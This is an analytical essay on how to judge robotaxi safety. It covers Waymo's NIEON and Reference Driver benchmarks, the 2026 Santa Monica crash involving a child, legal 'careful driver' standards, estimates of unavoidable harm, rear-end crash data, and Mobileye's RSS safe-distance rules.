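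A bigger problem than the sample size is that NIEON does not model driving before the conflict. It takes over the simulated car when evasive action is due, at the speed and position Waymo's software had chosen. In one Chandler crash, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. Waymo's software drove at the limit, so NIEON started at that speed and could not slow to below the original impact speed. Its higher starting speed gave NIEON a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver, even though it models a sober, attentive driver.

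Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to isolate how well the software reacts. They say that it does not test how well the software avoids conflicts, and suggest that a second reference model could do that. The design works against Waymo in one way, because its software gets no credit against the model for the 20 collisions it avoided by driving sensibly. But a system that approached every blind corner too fast could still outperform the model driver, because the model would have to approach just as fast.

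### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Five days later, Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car had detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported that, in the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so on these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the modeled driver would have. Waymo called this a demonstration of its "material safety benefit".

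Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, objected that fast reactions are only part of good driving. He pointed out that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite slower reflexes. He told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off early enough not to need a panic stop, or would have taken another route. Koopman makes the same complaint in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* about companies that describe such crashes as physically unavoidable.

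Waymo's figures suggest that a slightly lower starting speed would have let the car stop before reaching the child. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduced that square by 17² − 6² = 253. This is more than 15² = 225, so a car that began at 15 miles per hour would have stopped just short of the child with the same braking over the same distance. The attentive human in Waymo's model braked later, reducing the square by only 17² − 14² = 93. The square root of 93 is 9.6, so even that driver would have stopped in time from about 9 miles per hour, and probably from somewhat more, because a slower car also covers less ground before the driver reacts.

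This rough calculation assumes that the child would have appeared at the same distance ahead, that the road allowed the same braking, and that Waymo's speeds are accurate. Still, a difference of two miles per hour in approach speed could have turned the collision into a near miss, and Waymo's comparison gives both drivers the same approach speed.

The National Transportation Safety Board has since published preliminary findings, but no verdict, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto the street where the crash happened. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth car, went round its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a school zone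 with a limit of 25, about 40 feet past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15.

So the car was well within the speed limit, which counts in Waymo's favour. But it had let a passenger out at the school moments before, and a child is likely to step out from a queue of cars outside a school at that hour. She had also crossed most of the car's path, since she came from its left and the impact was near its right headlight. If the car had arrived a little later, it might have missed her.

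The preliminary findings don't give a probable cause or an impact speed, so they don't confirm Waymo's figure of 6 miles per hour. The safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a separate investigation in January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Koopman raises the same question, which a comparison with NIEON cannot answer.

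### The Reference Driver

In 2026 Waymo and TU Delft, a Dutch university, published a more ambitious model in *Nature Communications*, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver (ReD). Waymo (2026) describes it as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark" that can model how a driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, which seems to answer Koopman.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models drivers using active inference, a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep their experience close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means making progress in the correct lane without hitting anything. The model implements this as a cycle that repeats several times a second.

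The modelled driver first perceives the scene with human limitations. It receives only the size of the car ahead in its view and how fast that size is growing, not the car's speed, and it cannot detect very slow growth. It then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, weighted towards those that follow the rules of the road. Once the other vehicle breaks a rule, for instance by drifting over the centre line, the weighting loosens and the modelled driver also considers more dangerous paths.

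Next the model scores its current plan against those paths. The score falls if the plan is likely to end in a collision, leaves too small a safety margin, departs from the desired speed or lane, or needs harsh braking or steering. A bad score counts as surprise, which adds up over time. When the total crosses a threshold, the model samples a limited number of new plans and picks the best. It adds 0.2 seconds if the driver has to move a foot from one pedal to the other. Unlike NIEON, which commits to one manoeuvre, ReD can revise a swerve halfway through.

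In one simulated run, the modelled driver is following another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car in front brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 for enough surprise to build up, and 0.2 to move its foot, so it starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further tuning, on a third kind, in which a car turns right on red into the driver's path. The human data came from a Canadian driving simulator, with 26 people's first responses in each of two versions. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the people, the model avoided most collisions when the other car started from a standstill and often crashed when the other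 car turned without stopping. This is a good result for a model that had not been tuned on the scenario, though the human sample was small and the data came from a simulator rather than real traffic.

The model also reproduces human failure. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, most people crashed into the oncoming car when it drifted over at a middling angle that left no clear way out on either side. The model crashed in 82 percent of its runs. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 52 percent, so people crashed partly because they can't think through many options in a second or two.

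This makes ReD a better description of people, but it is awkward for a safety benchmark. If most drivers crash in some situation, an accurate model of them will too, and an automated car could match the model while crashing most of the time. The researchers give a reason not to require a car to avoid every crash. Their version of the model with no uncertainty about where the other car would go escaped every time by swerving early. But that was partly luck, because the same swerve could cause a head-on crash if the other driver steered back into the correct lane.

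ReD does not yet meet Koopman's objection. It could in principle, because its scoring includes safety margins and it extends an earlier model of routine driving that dealt with blocked views. But its three main tests all involve another vehicle that forces an emergency. In the braking test, the modelled driver's preferred speed is the speed at which the test begins, so a driver who started too fast would prefer to keep going too fast. Schumann and colleagues also say that the model needs better ways of perceiving a pedestrian who steps into the street ahead, and they leave fuller treatment of people hidden behind obstacles to later work. Both limitations apply to the Santa Monica case, where the girl stepped into the street from behind an obstacle.

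To settle a case like hers, someone would have to specify the speed a careful driver prefers when passing a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time, and check that speed against how careful drivers behave there. Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so people outside the company could attempt this.

### Careful drivers in the law

Lawmakers have also written imagined drivers into their rules. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, sets some fixed tests, including the cut-in formula described earlier. For situations outside those tests, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex offers a numerical model of that driver as guidance. Scanlon and colleagues criticise this kind of model because its reaction time is the same however urgent the conflict.

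| | NIEON | First model driver in Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| The clock starts | at the first surprising evidence | for a cut-in, when the other car's centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane |
| Delay before braking | 0.63 seconds plus 0.47 × ramp-up time, in rear-end conflicts | 1.15 seconds (0.4 to judge the risk and 0.75 to start braking) |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.28 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
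| Full braking | 8.3 metres per second squared | 7.6 metres per second squared |
| Swerving | yes | no |

The UN's driver brakes later than NIEON when danger builds up in less than about 1.1 seconds, and sooner when it builds up more slowly. The comparison is approximate because the two models' response times are measured from different events. The UN's driver also brakes more gently throughout, so it is easier to beat in sudden conflicts. Like NIEON, it inherits its starting speed. When the UN raised the permitted speed from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour in 2022, it added a second model driver that brakes gently before a conflict becomes urgent. That is a step towards Koopman's careful driver, but only for motorway traffic. Drafts of the UN's newer and broader rules on automated driving have kept the phrase "competent and careful".

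Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, but gives no numbers. The government must frame the principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The Act therefore combines a comparison with an imagined driver and something close to a positive risk balance, and a manufacturer could not satisfy it just by improving on the present mixture of good and bad drivers.

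British courts already know this driver. Careless driving is an offence there, and the test is whether someone drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver, in light of what they knew or should have known. Going too fast past a school can fail that test even if the driver then brakes superbly. If regulators read the 2024 Act in the same way, they will have to look at how a vehicle behaved before the conflict, which neither NIEON nor the first UN model can tell them. (Negligence law has its own imagined figure, the reasonable person.)

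Careful driving is hard to define in advance. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in Changing Lanes, a newsletter that favours automated driving, is sympathetic to Koopman's standard but lists several problems with it. Two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong. If regulators define care only after a crash, they can always find that the car should have gone slower, and no system could ever be cleared. Companies might respond by avoiding complicated streets. A stricter standard may also delay the technology, leaving more driving to drunk or tired people.

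The worry about hindsight is serious in general but weak in the Santa Monica case, as Changing Lanes concedes, because anyone could have recognised the signs of danger before the child ran out. The essay proposes firm requirements where the risk is obvious, such as in school zones during operating hours, and disclosure elsewhere. Regulators would also commit to not treating a bad outcome as automatic proof of fault. This seems sensible, and engineers could write the requirements into a reference driver as a maximum approach speed. But somebody still has to decide where a requirement ends, and in Santa Monica the 15-mile-per-hour limit ended about 40 feet too soon.

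## Estimating the harm that the agent could not have prevented

A model driver such as NIEON shows how an attentive person would have handled a conflict, but a better driver or a better machine might have avoided more. The irreducible risk floor is what even the best policy would leave, given how others behave, and it depends on how useful the agent must remain:

F(u) = min H(π, σ), over all policies π whose usefulness is at least u

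Here u is the minimum usefulness the operator or the public will accept, such as an average speed or a number of trips per day.

F is a minimum, so every fleet that does the job has a harm rate at or above F. A fleet's low crash rate therefore gives only an upper bound on F. Showing that F is not much lower than that rate requires an argument about policies that nobody has built.

Raising u leaves fewer policies to choose from, so F can only rise or stay the same. Speed is the clearest example. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 6 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 25 metres from 20, not counting reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the faster car cannot stop in time, but the slower one can if it reacts within about 0.4 seconds. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section on motion planning, describes the general pattern,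 in which the region from which a vehicle can no longer avoid an obstacle grows with the square of its speed.

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) examines cases where a pedestrian steps out from a hidden spot, which people often call unavoidable. It finds that designers must make assumptions to decide which of these situations the car can still control and which belong to its remaining risk. Slower driving would prevent more of the collisions, but it can also hold up traffic and irritate other road users. The amount of harm the car cannot prevent therefore depends on the speed chosen for it.

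The floor also changes when other people's behavior or equipment changes. Waymo says that automatic emergency braking makes a car about 50 percent less likely to run into the one ahead. If every car behind a robotaxi had this braking, the robotaxi's floor for those crashes would be roughly half what it would be if none did, even if the robotaxi's own software stayed the same.

### Inevitable collision states

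How early the agent may act matters just as much. A robot is in an *inevitable collision state* if it will eventually collide whatever path it then follows (*Inevitable collision states*). *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of another vehicle swerving so abruptly into a car's path that all the car's possible trajectories end in a crash. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that some crashes would be unavoidable even for a car that knew everything about its surroundings and reacted almost instantly.

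A crash belongs to the floor only if no policy that does the job would have kept the car out of a state in which it could no longer avoid the collision, or at least not without causing as much harm elsewhere. Counting the crashes in which the car was in such a state doesn't estimate the floor, because every crash passes through one. Even a drunk driver who has run a red light can't avoid the collision a tenth of a second before impact.

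In *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo simulates how its car would have handled the situation that led to a real crash. Waymo's car approaches a green light while another car speeds towards the red light on the crossing road. The software predicts that the other driver will not stop, so Waymo's car slows down well before the junction and lets the other car pass. An analyst who looked only at the last half second of the original crash might have called it unavoidable.

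However, a car that brakes early for every possible danger soon stops being useful. The study of reachability (computing everywhere that each vehicle could get to) found that when the car looks further ahead, a collision is less likely, but its emergency controller takes over much more often.

Looking ahead also requires predicting what others will do. Another paper with the same main title, *Inevitable Collision States*, replaces the yes-or-no definition with a probabilistic one, because the future paths of moving obstacles are generally unknown. An analyst who expects other drivers to be reckless will find more unavoidable crashes than one who expects them to obey the law.

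*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* accepts that nobody can guarantee a robot will never collide in general, and uses a weaker guarantee called passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. This is useful for design but gives a poor estimate of the harm the agent could not have prevented, because a crash would count as unpreventable even if the car had stopped for no reason in a fast lane. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car had stopped before 28 of its 64 police-reportable crashes, and all 28 would count as unpreventable by this standard.

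### Replaying fatal crashes

One way to estimate the harm that an agent could not have prevented is to simulate the agent in crashes that have already happened. Scanlon and colleagues did this in the Chandler study, which covered 72 of the city's 107 fatal crashes over ten years. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' paths and speeds without knowing that Waymo would use the reconstructions.

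The software obeys the speed limit, so if the researchers had just put it in place of a speeding driver, it would often have arrived too late to meet the other car. They adjusted its timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not detect the other vehicle, then let it drive normally. The simulated other driver did nothing to avoid the crash. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

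The software avoided every crash as the initiator and 32 of 39 as the responder. In 20 of those 32, it did so without steering sharply or braking harder than half the force of gravity. Calm early driving could therefore have prevented most of the preventable harm, and an estimate that began at the emergency would not have counted it.

The software made four of the other seven crashes less severe, all of them after another vehicle had turned left across its path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 to 0.7 percent. In another, where a motorcyclist made the turn, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 miles per hour and the risk from 48 to 37 percent. That case accounts for more than half of the injury risk that remained across the four crashes.

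The seven remaining collisions are 18 percent of the responder cases. If the 39 cases are treated as a random sample, the true share could be from about 8 to 34 percent. Even that share is only an upper bound on the unavoidable share for this kind of conflict, because a later version of the software might avoid some of the seven. The adjusted timing probably makes the share too high as well. Some drivers may have misjudged the gap and turned only because the car was speeding, and a car at the legal speed would never have met that conflict.

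Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The simulations mostly left out surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the software's view or its escape route. Scanlon and colleagues also say that some of the avoided intersection crashes were close calls.

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind: once while it waited at a red light, once as it began to move after the light turned green, and once while it travelled at constant speed. Waymo has said publicly that the software avoided or mitigated every crash except these. By setting them aside, Waymo treats them as the floor, meaning the harm that the software could not have prevented. Excluding them would raise the share of responder crashes avoided from 32 in 39 (82 percent) to 32 in 36 (89 percent).

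### The crashes that shrink least

Real crash records offer another way to estimate this harm. If the agent has nearly eliminated some kinds of crash and barely reduced others, the latter may be those it can do least to prevent. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes through June 2026, the reduction differs greatly between kinds of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human benchmark rate | Waymo | Difference |
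|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

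Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. An earlier version of Waymo's table showed the same pattern, with 57 front-to-rear injury crashes where 102 were expected, and 10 injury crashes at intersections where 262 were expected. The two versions overlap, so they are not independent evidence, but the contrast has lasted as the mileage has grown.

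The intersection figure shows the risk of calling crashes unavoidable too soon. Many intersection crashes start when someone else runs a light or turns without looking, and an observer with only human crash records might have counted many of them in the floor. Waymo's record shows that the floor for injury crashes at intersections is at most about 4 percent of the human rate, at least on the streets where it drives.

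The front-to-rear figure is harder to interpret because it combines cars that hit the vehicle ahead with cars that were hit from behind. The airbag data suggest that most cases are of the second kind. Front airbags usually deploy in the car that hits the other. Among all Waymo crashes in which any airbag deployed, only about one in six involved an airbag deploying in the Waymo itself, compared with about two thirds for human drivers.

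### Whether a car can help being hit from behind

Teoh and colleagues, whose IIHS study covers Waymo's driverless miles through 2024, separated the two roles in crashes between two vehicles.

| Role in a two-vehicle rear-end crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
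| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind, because each such crash has one vehicle in each role. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers do, as one would expect from a system that can't be distracted by a phone. But other drivers also ran into Waymo's cars 40 percent less often. If the car in front had no influence over these crashes, and the traffic behind it were the same, Waymo's cars should be hit from behind as often as human-driven cars.

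Driving style could explain the difference. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes automated cars as keeping large gaps and slowing smoothly, which gives the driver behind more time. For example, suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the front car also brakes at 7, the driver behind needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision, so the cars collide. If the front car brakes at 4, the same inattentive driver stops with more than 4 metres to spare. To stop at the same point with the gentler braking, the front car only has to start braking about 12 metres sooner.

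Large gaps also attract cut-ins, and *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* raises the concern that human drivers may exploit an automated car's caution by cutting in closer. A car's planner can take the risk to others into account directly. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) calculates that if an automated car accepts 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk to itself, the risk to each other road user can fall by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The risk to both the car and other road users also falls when they find the car's movements predictable.

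Other explanations are unrelated to how the car drives. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones, and slow impacts are less likely to be worth reporting. The difference could also be chance, since the interval just includes a ratio of 1. The result also depends on how Teoh and colleagues judged which crashes a reasonable person would report. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 22 of these crashes instead of 13, so nine more would have erased the difference, and the researchers set aside 209 front-to-rear crashes across all companies as too minor.

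Waymo's injury data make the 40 percent look doubtful. In the human benchmark of 169 front-to-rear crashes, the car should have been the one hit from behind in about half, or roughly 85. If Waymo's 88 crashes divide as those in the IIHS study did, with 13 of 15 being cases where the Waymo car was hit from behind, then other drivers hit its cars from behind in about 76, only 10 percent fewer than the 85. The two sources count different outcomes, and Waymo includes every alleged injury, so they could both be right. But it is not yet clear that Waymo's cars get hit from behind much less often than human-driven ones.

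Data from other companies leave this question open. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crash types in federal records from all operators, using the number of times a car gets hit in place of its mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them, compared with 1.00 for human drivers. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio makes them look safer than they are.

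Jang looks for this problem and finds no sign of it, because driverless cars were stationary in a smaller share of their rear-end crashes (52 percent) than human-driven cars were (65 percent). This is only weakly reassuring, since a car that brakes too sharply may well be hit while it is still moving, which would lower the stationary share.

Individual crash descriptions are more useful. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes every contact in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, mostly with a trained operator on board. It also includes contacts that, according to simulation, would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 15 of the 16 rear-end events. In eight of those 15, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for a signal or traffic, and in two it was moving at a steady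 speed. In the other five, it had slowed or stopped while turning, and the driver behind failed to respond in time.

A different policy might have prevented some of those five, perhaps by slowing earlier before the turn or choosing a route with easier turns. It is harder to see what the car could have done at a red light. Schwall and colleagues expect many collisions that are "simply unavoidable" while people share the road, and they are probably right. They also stress that an automated car should move in ways others can predict, which implies that some of these collisions are avoidable. Waymo says its totals include crashes into cars that had stopped unexpectedly in the road, but its table does not show how many of the 88 were of that kind.

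"Hit from behind" describes which vehicle struck which. The floor, meaning the harm that the agent could not have prevented, is an unknown part of that category. Even if Waymo's vehicles were hit from behind at exactly the human rate, that rate would still include preventable crashes, because human drivers also brake late and stop in awkward places.

### Scoring the agent against the floor

If the floor were known, it would allow a fairer score. An agent that removes 60 percent of the harm has done very well if only 70 percent was removable. With B as the benchmark rate, H as the agent's rate and F as the floor, all for the same work in the same conditions, the share of preventable harm that the agent has removed is

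floor-adjusted score = (B − H) / (B − F)

With B = 100, H = 40 and F = 30, the score is 60/70, or 86 percent. Raising the estimate of the floor, F, to 38 increases the score to 60/62, or 97 percent, although the agent causes just as much harm. To earn the same 97 percent with the floor at 30, the developers would have to cut the agent's harm from 40 to about 32, which would cost much more than commissioning a study that finds more crashes unavoidable.

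The score is most open to abuse when the agent is only slightly better than the benchmark. Since F must lie between zero and H, the score can be anywhere from 1 − H/B to 100 percent. If B = 100, an agent with H = 90 has removed a tenth of the harm, but it scores 91 percent if F is set at 89. The choice of F matters less for Waymo's injury crashes, where H is low. The unadjusted reduction is 82 percent, and treating all 88 front-to-rear crashes as unavoidable raises the score to about 90 percent.

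Anyone who publishes an adjusted score should therefore give the unadjusted score beside it and state what the floor assumes about speed, the time allowed for early action and the behaviour of others. The developer should not set the floor. Rival fleets' records can help to check it, because the floor cannot be higher than the harm recorded by any fleet doing the same work. If another company drove the same streets at the same times, was equally useful, and had 60 front-to-rear injury crashes over the distance in which Waymo had 88, a floor of 88 could no longer be defended.

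## Safe-distance rules and what they guarantee

A developer who can't estimate how much harm an agent is unable to prevent can still promise how the agent will behave, and engineers can sometimes prove that the software keeps that promise. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of driving rules, is the best-known attempt to do this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to be reasonably careful without defining that in metres and seconds. They present their proof as an alternative to billions of miles of testing.

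In plain words, the five rules are:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on a right of way that others are not giving you.
4. Take care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The rule about the car ahead has the simplest formula, and much of the published criticism concerns it.

### The gap to the car ahead

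Suppose two cars are driving in the same lane and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably could. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, though perhaps less hard than the front car. The gap was safe if the rear car still stops without hitting the front car.

The calculation needs six quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
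- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_r is the least braking that the rear car is sure to apply afterwards.
- b_f is the hardest braking that the designer assumes of the front car.

Before it brakes, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's whole stopping distance minus the front car's:

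d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero. The table gives the gap for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a = 2 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared. The values are only illustrative.

| | Human-like follower | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1 s | 0.3 s |
| Assured braking | 4 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
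| Distance before braking | 21.0 m | 6.1 m |
| Distance while braking | 60.5 m | 30.3 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 56.5 m | 11.4 m |

Suppose the front car can in fact brake at 10 metres per second squared. It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the machine needed a gap of 16.4 metres but had only 11.4. In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 8.4 metres per second, or 30 kilometres per hour. It might still avoid a crash, because the formula uses pessimistic assumptions about the rear car. If the machine had been holding a steady speed and could brake at 8 instead of 7, it would stop with 40 centimetres to spare. But the guarantee no longer holds, and the machine cannot detect this beforehand.

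RSS's pessimistic assumptions let it catch dangers that ordinary emergency braking systems miss. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's follow-up paper, describes a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 3 centimetres behind another that is doing 9.99. At those speeds they would take three seconds to touch, so an ordinary emergency braking system would not react. With the machine's values, RSS would require a gap of about 4.9 metres. The paper proposes adding RSS to cars that people drive, with automatic braking whenever the driver lets the gap become unsafe.

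### Dangerous situations and proper responses

A short lengthwise gap is harmless if the other car is two lanes away. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, using a similar worst case in which both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then correct. A small margin must still remain between them. A situation is *dangerous* when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too small.

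A car must then carry out its *proper response*, which depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If the cars were already in one lane and the gap between them shrank, the rear car must accelerate by no more than a during the response time and then brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than b_f.

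When two cars drive side by side, the lengthwise gap is already too small, so the danger begins when one moves sideways towards the other. Both must then stop moving towards each other, which in practice restrains the car cutting in. Under this definition, a cut-in is reckless if the car makes it while the lengthwise gap is below the minimum.

If the other driver ignores these duties and a crash is imminent, the car must brake or swerve to avoid it, provided it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. At junctions RSS gives one route priority, but a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

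The rule about blocked views is the least settled. A car that allowed for every hidden danger could never pull out past a building, because something might be approaching at any speed. RSS therefore lets the designer assume a maximum speed for hidden road users, which can vary with the place and the conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the designer may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not jump out.

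On that assumption, a car could obey RSS and still hit the girl in Santa Monica. A regulator could set a stricter limit outside schools, and the same rule would then require the car to slow down. RSS provides a formula for taking care around hidden people, but someone else has to choose the number that determines whether the car must slow down in this case.

### The proof and its assumptions

In a single lane where nobody cuts in, a compliant car never hits the car ahead. The proof is by induction over time.

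Under RSS, a parked car may not set off while the gap is unsafe, so it begins driving in a safe state. It cannot collide while the gap stays safe, because the gap must fall below the minimum before it can reach zero. When the gap does fall below the minimum, the car starts the proper response at once, and the minimum gap leaves just enough room for that response to work even if the front car brakes at b_f. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car waits for a safe gap before it moves off. In both cases the car is back in a state where the argument began, so the same argument covers every later dangerous moment.

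*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), which restates RSS in formal logic, requires the safety condition to be one that a computer can test using only current positions and speeds. The software doesn't need to predict what the other driver intends, but the proof still relies on limits to what that driver might do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions occur if everyone complies. Two cars can collide only after their situation has become dangerous, and the proper responses then prevent the collision. These responses never conflict, because each one only limits how a car may accelerate, so a car surrounded by others can satisfy them all by obeying the strictest limit. To cover blocked views, they add an induction over distance, starting with pairs of road users too close for anything to be hidden between them.

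RSS never requires a front car to speed up when another car approaches too fast from behind, because this duty would contradict the duty to brake if there might be an obstacle ahead at the same moment. RSS also gives no credit for the early, gentle braking that may help a car avoid being hit from behind. The proof about the car ahead does not cover being hit from behind, which accounted for 13 of Waymo's 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study.

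Both proofs also need several things to be true of the world:

- The front car never brakes harder than b_f and never rolls backwards.
- The sensors report distances and speeds correctly. If the machine in the example overestimates the front car's speed by just 1 metre per second, it needs another 2.4 metres.
- The rear car responds within ρ and then really does brake at b_r. To brake at 7 metres per second squared on a level road, its tyres need a friction coefficient of at least 0.71, which is realistic on dry asphalt but not on ice.

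The claim about the car ahead is still useful in today's traffic because it relies on few assumptions about the other driver. The claim that nobody crashes if everyone complies is useful mainly because it shows that the rules are consistent with one another, which is worth knowing before they become law.

### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing the parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A higher b_f makes the guarantee hold in more cases but lengthens the gap. If b_f is infinite, the designer treats every car ahead as if it were stationary, and the machine in the example needs a gap of 36.4 metres instead of 11.4.

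Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour. If every driver kept the human-like gap of 56.5 metres at 20 metres per second, a lane of five-metre cars would carry fewer than 1,200 an hour, compared with nearly 4,400 at the machine's gap.

A sensible designer would keep the car well outside this minimum gap and treat RSS as a backstop. At that speed, the car covers 11.4 metres in little more than half a second. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, which would be 36 metres here. Setting b_r high also has a drawback, because the car must brake that hard whenever the gap becomes unsafe. Braking at 7 metres per second squared is violent, and the human driver behind has to cope with it. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping classes any braking above 5 metres per second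 squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

A manufacturer that chose its own value for b_f could shorten its cars' following distances and journey times by assuming that other cars have poor brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want the values set by regulation, possibly with different ones for robots and humans, and for wet or icy roads. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* gives the main role to industry and standards bodies, with regulators probably acting as facilitators.

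The main result so far is IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering institute IEEE in April 2022. It lists what a designer must assume about other road users in a set of common situations, such as following another car or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For a car following another, for example, the designer must assume some maximum braking by the vehicle ahead. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

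IEEE 2846 leaves open the values of its limits, such as how hard a car might brake. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard sets only a minimum and expects regulators or manufacturers to refine it. IEEE's working group has since written a guide to finding suitable values, and says that neither document guarantees the safety of the whole system. The standard doesn't cover perception errors. In introductory slides that IEEE (2022) published shortly before the standard, the group claimed that only IEEE 2846 offers "a framework for acceptable risk". That claim goes too far, because the standard doesn't set the values of its limits.

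Measurements help in choosing limits, but somebody still has to decide how rare an event must be before a designer can ignore it. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used the standard's method to derive numerical limits from recorded traffic. IEEE's slides list maximum pedestrian speeds from several studies, ranging from 1.8 metres per second for a walker to 12.4 for a runner, which is about as fast as Usain Bolt ever ran. A car that allowed for a pedestrian running at that top speed from behind every van would hardly move.

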